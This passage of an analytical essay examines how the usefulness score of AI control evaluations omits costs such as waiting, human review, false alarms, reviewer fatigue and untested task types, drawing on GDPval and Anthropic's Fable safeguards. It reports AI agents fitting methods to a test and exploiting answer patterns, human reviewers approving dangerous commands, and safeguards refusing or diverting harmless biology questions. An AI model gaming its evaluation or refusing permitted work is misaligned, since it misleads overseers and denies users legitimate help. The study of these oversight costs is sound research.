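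People who are free to leave react differently. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 324,029 conversations on a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. They used days when a provider was congested to separate the effect of waiting from that of harder questions. Doubling the wait lowered the share of visitors who asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23 percent. When visitors voted for the better answer, one that had been slow for its length did not win detectably more or less often than the other, though such a comparison can't detect the effect of a delay to both answers. The drop in follow-up questions shows that judgments of the answers alone can miss a drawback of waiting, but it doesn't directly measure lost productivity.

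Most of that loss came from the slowest conversations. Visitors were about equally likely to continue at any typical wait from 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, the share who continued was 3.6 percentage points lower than in the fastest tenth.

None of these experiments measures the monetary cost of a 40-minute delay to an unattended agent. For people who wait at a screen, the pattern Chen and colleagues found is a reason to report the longest waits as well as the average. A check that takes 1 second in 19 cases out of 20 and 100 seconds in the other averages about 6 seconds. Over 400 blocking checks, it adds about 40 minutes, the same as a steady 6-second check, but a person at the screen would sit through about 20 waits of 100 seconds.

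## Human labor

Besides waiting for a supervised system, people check work that the safety measures flag, approve actions before the model takes them, and redo tasks the model fails. The earlier comparison with human prices included the cost of redoing tasks but assumed that checking was free.

A control evaluation can leave this labor out because it can run without human reviewers. The evaluator can simulate the reviewer with a fixed rule or another AI model, or assume that a person would have answered correctly at no cost. S then includes the benefit of the review, but no figure includes the hours it would take.

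Systems with almost the same success rate can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed 39.2 percent human review and the other 29.6 percent. In the running example, with its 40-point gap, a 0.3-point difference would change U by less than 0.01, yet the first system needed about a third more review.

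Tasks that count as solved can still need human work. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers reviewed 15 changes an AI agent had made to real software projects and found none ready to use. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to finish one, or 26 minutes if it had passed the project's tests. At 26 minutes each, the 124 tasks the supervised system solves in the running example would need another 54 hours of human work. Newer agents probably leave less to fix, but pass rates don't measure how much less.

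Comparisons of speed often leave out the time spent on review and correction. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), agents typically finished an audit document in seven to twelve minutes, while an auditor would take an estimated two to twelve hours. The estimates exclude senior review and corrections, so the comparison doesn't show that an audit firm would save that much time.

### OpenAI's estimate for professional work

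OpenAI included review and rework when it analyzed GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks such as preparing reports, spreadsheets and presentations. For the benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without telling them which was which. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert rated its work better.

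They then imagined a professional who asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. They called this "try 1 time, then fix it":

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

On the 220 tasks in the analysis, a professional took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39 percent. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which gives a speedup of 404 / 360 = 1.12.

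The table gives the published results for four models and the minutes calculated from the formula. A speedup below 1 means the professional would have been faster without the model. With repeated tries, the professional keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough.

| Model | Win rate | Speedup, model time only | Minutes per task, one try | Speedup, one try | Speedup, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
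| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 464 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 398 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 373 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 360 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

OpenAI's announcement of GDPval said that models could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that this figure includes only the model's time. GPT-5's speedup falls from a factor of 90 to 1.12 when a person has to read the drafts and replace the bad ones.

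### The break-even win rate

The earlier rule for money, that an AI attempt pays off when its cost divided by its success rate is less than the human price, also works for time. The model saves time only if

win rate > (model time + review time) / human time

The break-even rate is 109 / 404, or about 27 percent, without the model's time, and 28 percent with GPT-5's 4.5 minutes included. Below that rate, the professional loses more time reviewing drafts than the good drafts save.

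The break-even point is the same if the professional keeps retrying the model until it produces a good draft, because the expected time is (model time + review time) / win rate. Retrying increases the time saved by a model above the break-even point and the time wasted by a model below it. With GPT-4o, a professional would have to read eight drafts on average to find a good one, which takes more than twice as long as doing the task by hand.

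Measured in money, the break-even is slightly lower, at about 24 percent (86 / 361). Patwardhan and colleagues value the average task at $361 and the average review at $86.

### A weak model at zero

These four models can go on a scale like the one for U, with GPT-4o's win rate at 0 and GPT-5's at 1. o4-mini then scores (29.1 − 12.5) / (39.0 − 12.5), or 0.63. The last column gives the minutes saved per task compared with no AI.

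| | Win rate | Score | Minutes saved, one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0 | −60 |
| Break-even, as fast as no AI | 27% | 0.55 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 0.63 | 6 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 0.86 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1 | 44 |

Using o4-mini saves 6 minutes out of 44, or about 15 percent, though a reader who saw only the score would think that it delivers most of GPT-5's benefit.

The problem with the scale is its zero point. GPT-4o makes the professional an hour slower on each task, so the first 0.55 of the scale only makes up for that loss. Using minutes instead of win rates wouldn't fix this, because expected time falls linearly as the win rate rises. With GPT-4o at 0 and GPT-5 at 1, o4-mini would still be at 0.64.

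U has the same weakness when the trusted model is not worth using. If GDPval's times applied to the running example, the trusted model's 30 percent would be just above the break-even. In the 2025 control evaluation that Bhatt described, the trusted model solved nothing, so anyone who reviewed its work before doing the task would lose the review time on every task. An operator who would otherwise use employees without AI therefore needs to know where those employees' work falls on the scale. The evaluator can add it as another row, as in the table.

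### What the estimate leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues took the review times from their graders, who were ranking pieces of work, which isn't quite the same as deciding whether to send one to a client. Comparing two documents may take longer than reading one, but a professional who will be blamed for mistakes may check more carefully than a grader.

Professionals reported the task times, with corrections from other experts. The paper's speed analysis uses 404 minutes, but its summary of the same 220 tasks lists an average of 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes. With the longer time, the break-even would be 19 percent and o4-mini's speedup would be 1.11 instead of 1.02, but GPT-4o would still slow people down.

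Several assumptions make the model look worse than it is:

- A draft that is only as good as the professional's own counts as a failure.
- A failed draft is worth nothing, and the professional starts again from scratch.
- The professional never gets better at writing instructions or faster at reviewing.

The estimated speedup depends heavily on what is assumed about failed drafts. Lijo recalculates GPT-5's speedup assuming that repairing a failed draft takes anywhere from no work to a full redo, and gets a range from 1.12 to 3.56. The top of the range doesn't depend on the quality of the drafts, because someone would have to read every draft even if all of them were usable. Even a perfect, instant model could not achieve a speedup above 404 / 109, or about 3.7, unless reviewing got faster.

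Other simplifications favor the model. Win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell as tasks got longer, so the model fails most often on the tasks that take longest to redo. The published speedups can be reproduced from the overall averages, which don't reflect this pattern. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and have a 60 percent win rate, while the other half take 700 minutes and have a 20 percent win rate. The averages are 400 minutes and 40 percent, which gives 0.60 × 400 = 240 minutes of redoing per task. The true figure is (0.40 × 100 + 0.80 × 700) / 2 = 300 minutes.

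The formula also treats review as perfect. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) has a similar cost model, but in it checking catches only some errors, and the worker redoes only the tasks where an error is caught. A reviewer who misses errors therefore looks more efficient. If professionals noticed only half of the GPT-5 drafts that needed replacing, their expected time would fall from 360 to 237 minutes, and the speedup would rise from 1.12 to 1.71. But they would hand in a bad draft on about three tasks in ten.

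Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not estimate the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. When other experts rated the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the human version, about 3 percent of the ratings were catastrophic, which corresponds to fewer than two drafts per 100 tasks overall. GPT-5 saves only about 73 hours per 100 tasks. If reviewers missed two catastrophic drafts, they would save another 13 hours by not redoing them, but the total saving would disappear if each mistake took more than about 43 hours to fix.

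Lijo makes this calculation for a real experiment, in which consultants worked on a problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time. With GPT-4 and training in using it, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0 percent of the time. On average, each answer took 11.5 fewer minutes but added 0.245 wrong answers, so using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if someone could catch and correct a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that.

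### Newer models

All four models in OpenAI's analysis are old. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, it reported GDPval scores of 84.9 percent for that model and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. These scores count ties as well as wins, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 39 percent. But a tie is still a usable draft, so the new scores can go into the formula. If Opus 4.7 took as long per draft as GPT-5, the expected time would be 4.5 + 109 + 0.197 × 404 = 193 minutes, a speedup of about 2.1.

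Measured times show a smaller benefit. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) used records of professionals who did the same 220 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7. The professionals needed about 23 percent less time than people without AI, a speedup of 1.3, counting the time they spent writing instructions, waiting, reviewing and correcting.

Part of the difference may arise because the AI-assisted professionals spent some of their saved time improving their work. GLM 5.2, an AI model working alone, matched or beat them only about half as often as it did the unassisted professionals. Different people did the tasks in the two conditions, and Zeinali and colleagues weighted the occupations by their share of the economy. Still, these recorded times for whole tasks are better evidence than a formula that takes its review time from graders.

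Evidence from programming is less clear. METR (2026) describes an earlier experiment, with data from the first half of 2025, in which AI tools made experienced developers about 20 percent slower. METR started a new experiment in August 2025, but many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. It considers the new results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Lijo shows that the average from the first experiment is a poor guide to single tasks, because the same data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of them.

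With better models, review also makes up a larger share of the human labor. In the formula, it takes 30 percent of the expected time with GPT-5 and 56 percent with Opus 4.7, because there is less to redo. U partly reflects the time spent redoing tasks, since it counts a failed task as a loss, but it doesn't reflect the time spent on review.

### The workload from false alarms

Safety measures can add human reviews. Suppose an operator's agents take 10,000 actions a day, the safety measures flag 1 percent of them, and a person needs five minutes to review each flag. The 100 reviews would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, more than a full working day for one employee. Evaluators measure usefulness assuming the untrusted model is honest, so all 100 flags are false alarms.

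To compare this labor with U, it helps to convert it into minutes per task. If each task takes 400 actions, the agents do 25 tasks a day and the flags add 20 minutes to each. Assume that a person redoes every failed task, and that ordinary review takes equally long for all three systems. The share of the gap that the supervised system keeps, measured in human time saved, is then

U − (extra review time per task) / (human time per task × gap)

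Multiplying GDPval's 404 minutes by the running example's gap of 0.40 gives a denominator of about 162 minutes. The 20 minutes of false alarms reduce the share from 0.80 to 0.68.

| Actions flagged | Reviews per day | Hours of review per day | Extra minutes per task | Share of the gap in human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 100 | 8.3 | 20 | 0.68 |
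| 5% | 500 | 41.7 | 100 | 0.18 |

U is 0.80 in every row. At a flag rate of 5 percent, more than five people would work full time investigating false alarms, and the supervised system would save only slightly more labor than the trusted model alone.

The result also depends on how long the tasks would take a person. If they took one hour instead of 404 minutes, the denominator would be 24 minutes, and 20 minutes of false alarms per task would make the share slightly negative. An operator who uses AI for many short jobs can therefore spend much less human time reviewing each one.

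Flag rates in practice can be far below 1 percent. According to the news site AINews, a system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own coding agents reviewed tens of millions of agent runs in about five months and passed roughly 1,000 to people. At most one run in 10,000 was flagged, and many of the flagged runs were deliberate tests. At five minutes each, the human reviews would take about 83 hours. An operator can reduce this labor by flagging fewer runs, but doing so presumably makes the system less safe, so a flag rate is hard to interpret without safety results measured at the same setting.

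### Tired reviewers

These calculations assume that every minute of review is equally effective, but people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement, reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard it as a core weakness of human approval.

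Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, so they do object when they have something substantial to read. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

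Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it paid 1,053 testers to do a coding exercise and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Low stakes explain the decline within sessions less easily, because the stakes were low from the start.

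*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or deadlines instead of growing trust. Experience may help somewhat, since the Singapore document cites Anthropic data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often.

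Asking a person to review more requests can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a person who gets five requests will read each one, while a person who has already approved 300 harmless ones will probably approve a malicious one too. On this view, the safest number of requests is well below the maximum. An evaluator who assumes that reviewers stay attentive at a high flag rate leaves out the hours they spend and overstates the protection their review provides.

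Rested reviewers also miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. They often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it. Better interfaces may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

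Simulated reviewers fail differently from human reviewers. Lijo had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check financial briefs that each contained nine figures, and told it what each check and each missed error would cost. In 96 percent of the reviews where the model knew the true error rate, it checked either every figure or none, depending on which was cheaper. When Lijo told it that 3 percent of briefs contained an error, though the true rate was 30 percent, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. But the model corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. The people in *Looks Fine to Me* sometimes had the evidence in front of them and still missed the defect, so an evaluator can't use a simulated reviewer's error rate or speed to estimate those of employees.

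## Kinds of task that were not tested

An evaluator who forgot to record costs, delays or review time could measure them by rerunning the same tasks, but that wouldn't help with kinds of task that weren't in the test. The control evaluations by Bhatt's team and by Pramod and colleagues both relied mainly on system administration tasks. A company that wants supervised AI to draft contracts can learn very little from either evaluation about how much of the untrusted model's advantage it would keep.

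U is the score for the mix of tasks in the test. An operator needs the score for its own mix, which may contain quite different proportions of each kind of task.

### When 30 percent of the work is missing

Suppose the running example represents 70 percent of an operator's work, and the evaluator didn't test the kind of task that makes up the other 30 percent. On those untested tasks, the trusted model does worse and the safety measures interfere with the work much more.

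| | Share of use | T | N | S | Gap | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested work | 70% | 30% | 70% | 62% | 40 | 0.80 |
| Untested work | 30% | 10% | 70% | 22% | 60 | 0.20 |
| All work | 100% | 24% | 70% | 50% | 46 | 0.57 |

On 100 tasks of this mix, the untrusted model without safety measures solves 46 more than the trusted model, and the supervised system solves 26 more. The operator's true score is 26 / 46, or about 0.57. Based on the test, the operator would expect the safety measures to reduce the number of correct results by 8 per 100 tasks, but they reduce it by 20.

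Averaging the two scores by share of use gives 0.62, which is too high. As derived earlier, each kind of task counts in proportion to its share times its gap. The untested work is only 30 percent of the tasks, but the gap between the models is larger there, so it supplies 18 of the 46 extra results and gets 39 percent of the weight.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the June 2026 launch announcement for both models, Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. Long, complex tasks are also the most expensive to build, run and grade, which gives evaluators a practical reason to leave them out.

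A missing kind of task can lead an operator to choose the wrong system. A second supervised system that kept 70 percent of the gap on both kinds of work would score 0.70 both on the test and in use. The first system would score higher on the test, at 0.80, but lower in use, at 0.57.

In practice the operator wouldn't know the 0.20. If it knew only that the gap on the untested work was 60 points, and assumed U there was between 0 and 1, its overall score could be anything from 0.49 to 0.88.

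### Wrong proportions and cleaner tasks

A test may include every kind of task the operator has, but in the wrong proportions. The earlier test with 100 hard and 100 easy tasks had a U of 0.80 overall, 0.86 on the hard tasks and 0.40 on the easy ones. If only a fifth of the operator's tasks are hard, the supervised system's lead per 100 tasks is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 4 = 15.2, the gap is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 10 = 22, and U is 0.69. The operator can work this out without new testing if the evaluator has published the results for each kind, but the calculation can't account for kinds of task that weren't tested.

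The test version of a task may also be more clearly specified than the real one. For OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, Patwardhan and colleagues put all the necessary context into the instructions, and expert graders rated 89 percent of the tasks as well specified. They also tried shorter instructions, averaging 42 percent of the original length, which left out details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the task and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse with these, particularly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people.

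Messier tasks change U when they affect the three systems differently, for instance because the safety measures react to material that the clean version doesn't contain. If they cut T, N and S in half, U stays the same.

In Anthropic's Fable models, for example, automatic checks switch some requests to a weaker model when they detect a risky topic. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. The weaker model then handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, in which case the same text may trigger another switch. A test that starts a fresh conversation for every task, with one tidy file attached, would miss most of this behavior.

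### How much a broad test covers

GDPval is unusually broad for an AI benchmark. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US output. Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations with high total wages in which at least 60 percent of the work is digital. They compared the 220 tasks they released publicly with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. These tasks cover 208 of 1,470 listed occupational tasks, or 14 percent. The 1,470 must include only tasks from GDPval's own occupations, since spreading them across all 831 occupations in the wage statistics would leave fewer than two for each. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks and presumably covers more.

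Coverage is much higher for broader categories. The same 220 tasks involve 26 of O*NET's 41 work activities (63 percent) and 25 of its 35 skills (71 percent). So the test covers between a seventh and almost three quarters of the work, depending on how finely the work is divided. A division is useful for U if it separates tasks that are likely to differ in the gap or in the effect of the safety measures.

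Experts gave the individual tasks an average of 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represented the occupation. Coverage could still be low, because five tasks can each be typical of a job and still leave out most of it. The proportions are also artificial, because the public set has five tasks for every occupation, however many people work in it.

In some sectors every model did badly against the human professionals, but in government, retail and wholesale the strongest models came close to matching them. Results also varied by file type. GPT-5 did best on plain text, and Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every other format. If an operator's trusted model were GPT-5 and its untrusted model were Opus 4.1, the usefulness gap would be positive for spreadsheets and slides but negative for plain text, where the operator would have no reason to use the untrusted model.

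GDPval had no supervised system, so these differences concern only the models at the two ends of the scale. A study of AI training provides some evidence on whether the share of a gap that is closed can also differ between kinds of task.

### Anthropic's automated research study

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's answers. They scored each method by performance gap recovered, the counterpart of U in this kind of training. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. The three kinds of task were predicting which of two chat answers people prefer, judging whether a math solution is correct, and judging whether code is correct.

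Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat preferences, and their best result recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, and their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. The test included chat data from sources not used in training.

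Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to math and code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method recovered 0.94 on math but only 0.47 on code. The other recovered 0.75 on math and lowered performance on code. This second method relied heavily on the strong model's own guesses before training, which were much less accurate on code.

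Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The company's summary says this was the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was a different one, which had recovered 0.78 on the chat test. The models and data were new, but the kind of task had hardly changed, since it was again to judge which chat answers are more helpful. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't get a clear enough signal from the larger model, because they tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences. One trial of one method can't show that the agents' work is useless in production, but it does show that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee a gain there.

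The drop from 0.97 to 0.47 probably overstates how much U would fall in an ordinary control evaluation. The agents could submit results as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest and built the next round on it. An evaluator who measures a finished system once isn't fitting it to the test, but a developer who keeps adjusting safety measures until U looks good on one set of tasks is doing something similar to what the agents did, though more slowly.

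New tasks from the same field may not expose methods that exploit patterns in the data. On math, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and ignored the weak teacher altogether. Wen and colleagues disqualified such entries. They report that methods exploiting patterns like this also scored well on the harder, unfamiliar math and coding problems the team had set aside. They recommend testing on entirely new datasets and in several fields.

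The ranking of methods changed less between chat and code than the scores did. The best method closed nearly the whole gap on chat but only 0.47 of it on code. That was still twice as much as the human baseline, and the method still beat the older ones. The other method beat the older ones on chat but did not on code.

### Biology and cybersecurity on Claude Fable

U has been close to 0 in some fields for a widely used commercial product, so assuming 0.20 on the untested work is less extreme than it may look. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of approved organizations, and Fable 5 went to everyone, with extra safeguards. When the checks on Fable 5 detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it.

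These safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing the model, not to stop the model from working against its operator, so this is not a control evaluation. The same scale can still be used, with Opus 4.8 at 0 and Mythos 5 at 1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the safeguards don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. U is therefore near 1 in most fields and near 0 in a few.

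The overall average barely reflects the loss on biology and chemistry tasks. At launch, Fable 5's checks triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, so U would be about 0.95 if the gap between the two models were the same size on every task. But most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, went to the weaker model. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, published in Understanding AI, reports that even the question "What is protein?" was sent to the weaker model.

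How often the safeguards intervene depends heavily on the mix of tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects results from independent testers. Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 on about 8 percent of the tasks in one general index, most of them science questions. It took over on about 35 percent of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused and once counting every refusal as a failure.

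| Vals AI's results for Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (general) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The general index falls by about 0.2 percentage points, while the science test falls by almost 38, so a buyer who saw only the index would conclude that refusals hardly matter.

Counting refusals as failures overstates the loss for anyone who can use the weaker model's answer. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a September test of the next version, reports that the score on one coding benchmark falls from 85.02 to 79.03 percent if the 23 of 267 tasks diverted to weaker models count as failures. The difference is 16 tasks, so the weaker models solved 16 of the 23. On a scale like U's, switching to the weaker model scores 0, and refusing without an answer scores below 0.

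Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 60.9 percent for Mythos 5.1, 55.8 percent for Fable 5.1 and 52.3 percent for Opus 5. Setting Opus 5 at 0 and Mythos 5.1 at 1 gives Fable 5.1 a rough U of 3.5 / 8.6, or about 0.41, on this general coding test. The gap is small enough that chance could change this value a lot, and the diverted cybersecurity tasks went to the older Opus 4.8 rather than Opus 5. Still, the result suggests that a field people think of as unaffected can contain enough security work for diversion to remove a large share of a small gap.

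The share of sessions also doesn't reliably indicate the share of work. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research. When researchers follow that advice, they stop sending requests, and the share of diverted sessions falls even though nobody is better off. An operator should base its task mix on the work it wants done rather than on usage logs, which omit work that users were discouraged from sending.

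Biology may also deserve more weight than its share of tasks, because the gap between models seems large there. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80 percent of the time.

Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from August, reports about 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks. In September the company cut cybersecurity interventions in its coding tool by about 60 percent per session. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports further reductions of about 60 percent in cybersecurity and 40 percent in biology for Fable 5.2 in November. If the two biology cuts compound, roughly nine tenths of the original biology blocks are gone.

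Much of that improvement benefited people with questions about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. In August, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. For a drug developer outside Anthropic's access programs, U has probably stayed near 0 on that work. Unblocking the easy questions also added little, since an Opus model can presumably define a protein about as well as Fable can. The number of blocks can therefore fall by 90% while most of the advantage lost in a field is still missing.

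### Doesn't every test sample?

Error bars only cover sampling error among kinds of task that had a chance of getting into the sample, so they don't account for the error from leaving other kinds out. If the evaluator in the running example used 20,000 tasks instead of 200, the standard error of U would fall from 0.11 to 0.011. The estimate would settle at about 0.80, but the operator's true score would still be 0.57.

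The reply is stronger when the untested work is rare. No evaluator can test everything, and a rare kind of task can't change the total score much. If the untested work in the example were 5 percent of use instead of 30, the true score would be about 0.76, close enough to 0.80 for most decisions. The people who do that 5 percent would still lose four fifths of the untrusted model's advantage, as biologists did on Fable. Whether that loss matters depends on whether the operator is deciding for the whole company or for one laboratory.

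Reporting results by task type would solve part of the problem. If an evaluator publishes T, N and S for each kind of task, operators can calculate a score for their own mix of tasks. U for each kind isn't enough, because the weights also depend on the gaps. Separate results would also show where losses are concentrated and which kinds of task are missing, so operators could at least work out a range like the 0.49 to 0.88 above. They wouldn't make clean tasks more realistic. For that, the evaluator has to collect tasks from real work with their clutter left in, or compare the test with a trial in actual use.

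Dividing a test also makes each result less certain. If an evaluator splits 200 tasks into four kinds of 50 with similar success rates, the standard error of U doubles for each kind. It rises from 0.11 to 0.22 with separate samples, and from 0.045 to 0.09 with the same tasks and full overlap. GDPval's five public tasks per occupation are far too few to score each occupation separately. With many small groups, some will look unusually bad by chance, so the evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the results.

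A few broad groups of tasks are therefore more practical than dozens of narrow ones, as long as their boundaries follow the safety measures. For Fable, a single row for biology would average results for symptom questions, which the safety measures now allow, with results for drug design, which they don't.

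## One figure or several

An evaluator who measures money and labor as well as success has several figures for each system, and the best system may differ from one measure to another. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tested how well AI agents write training tasks for other models. A usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69 depending on the agent, and the ranking by cost didn't match the ranking by quality. An operator can settle such conflicts by converting every measure into dollars, but first has to decide how much a solved task is worth.

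### Net value per task

The net value of a system is what its successes are worth minus what they cost:

net value per task = worth of a success × success rate − inference cost − labor cost

Suppose a success is worth $10 and an attempt costs the same as in the earlier price comparison.

| | Worth of successes | Inference | Net value per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model alone | $3.00 | $0.10 | $2.90 |
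| Untrusted model without safety measures | $7.00 | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| Supervised system | $6.20 | $1.60 | $4.60 |

Scaled from 0 to 1 as before, the supervised system's net value is (4.60 − 2.90) / (6.00 − 2.90), or about 0.55, instead of 0.80.

Labor costs lower the score further. If the safety measures add one minute of human review per task at $60 an hour, the supervised system's net value falls to $3.60 and its score to about 0.23. With two minutes, the score is about −0.10, so the operator would do better with the trusted model alone. Checking that all three systems need equally doesn't affect the score, because it cancels out in both subtractions.

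METR (2026) describes a closely related measure, the expenditure-adjusted score. It is the score at which a free system would be as valuable to the operator as the real system is after its costs. In the running example, dividing net value by $10 gives 29 percent for the trusted model, 60 percent for the untrusted model and 36 percent for the supervised system with one minute of review. METR's version sets each system's spending at whatever amount gives the best result, while the running example fixes the price of an attempt.

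### Cheap and valuable tasks

If a success is worth $100 instead of $10, the supervised system with one minute of review scores about 0.75. The table shows other combinations.

| Worth of a success | No extra review | One minute | Two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.09 | −0.82 | −1.73 |
| $10 | 0.55 | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| $30 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| $100 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| $1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

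The costs that U omits therefore matter most when each success is worth little. U is an almost perfect guide to net value when a success is worth $1,000, but at $5, a supervised system that keeps four fifths of the gap in success is barely worth using, even without extra review.

"Cheap" here means cheap compared with the cost of attempting and reviewing the task. If a $100 task needs ten times as much inference as a $10 task and ten minutes of extra review instead of one, the score is 0.23 again. Valuable tasks tend to be longer, so an operator can't assume that a high price per task makes the other costs negligible.

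A more harmful failure affects the scores in the same way as a more valuable success. If a success brings in $10 and a failure costs $90, the difference is $100, so the scores are those in the $100 row. This works only if a failure costs the same under every system. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, point out that tests of web agents give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

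The scale stops working when a success is worth less than $2.25, the cost calculated earlier for each extra success from the untrusted model without safety measures. The trusted model is then the better choice, and both subtractions come out negative. If a success is worth $2 and there is no extra review, the supervised system loses 36 cents per task but scores 8.6.

The plain difference in net value avoids this. Health economists use it to compare treatments, under the name incremental net benefit:

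incremental net benefit = value per unit of health × extra health − extra cost

In *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria*, Eckermann (2024) lists as one advantage of net benefit over a ratio that it still ranks treatments sensibly when the extra health is zero or changes sign. If a success is worth $10, the supervised system with one minute of review has a net benefit 10 × 0.32 − 2.50, or $0.70, higher per task than the trusted model. If a success is worth $2 and there is no extra review, the difference is −$0.86 per task, which correctly shows a loss.

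### METR's expenditure horizon

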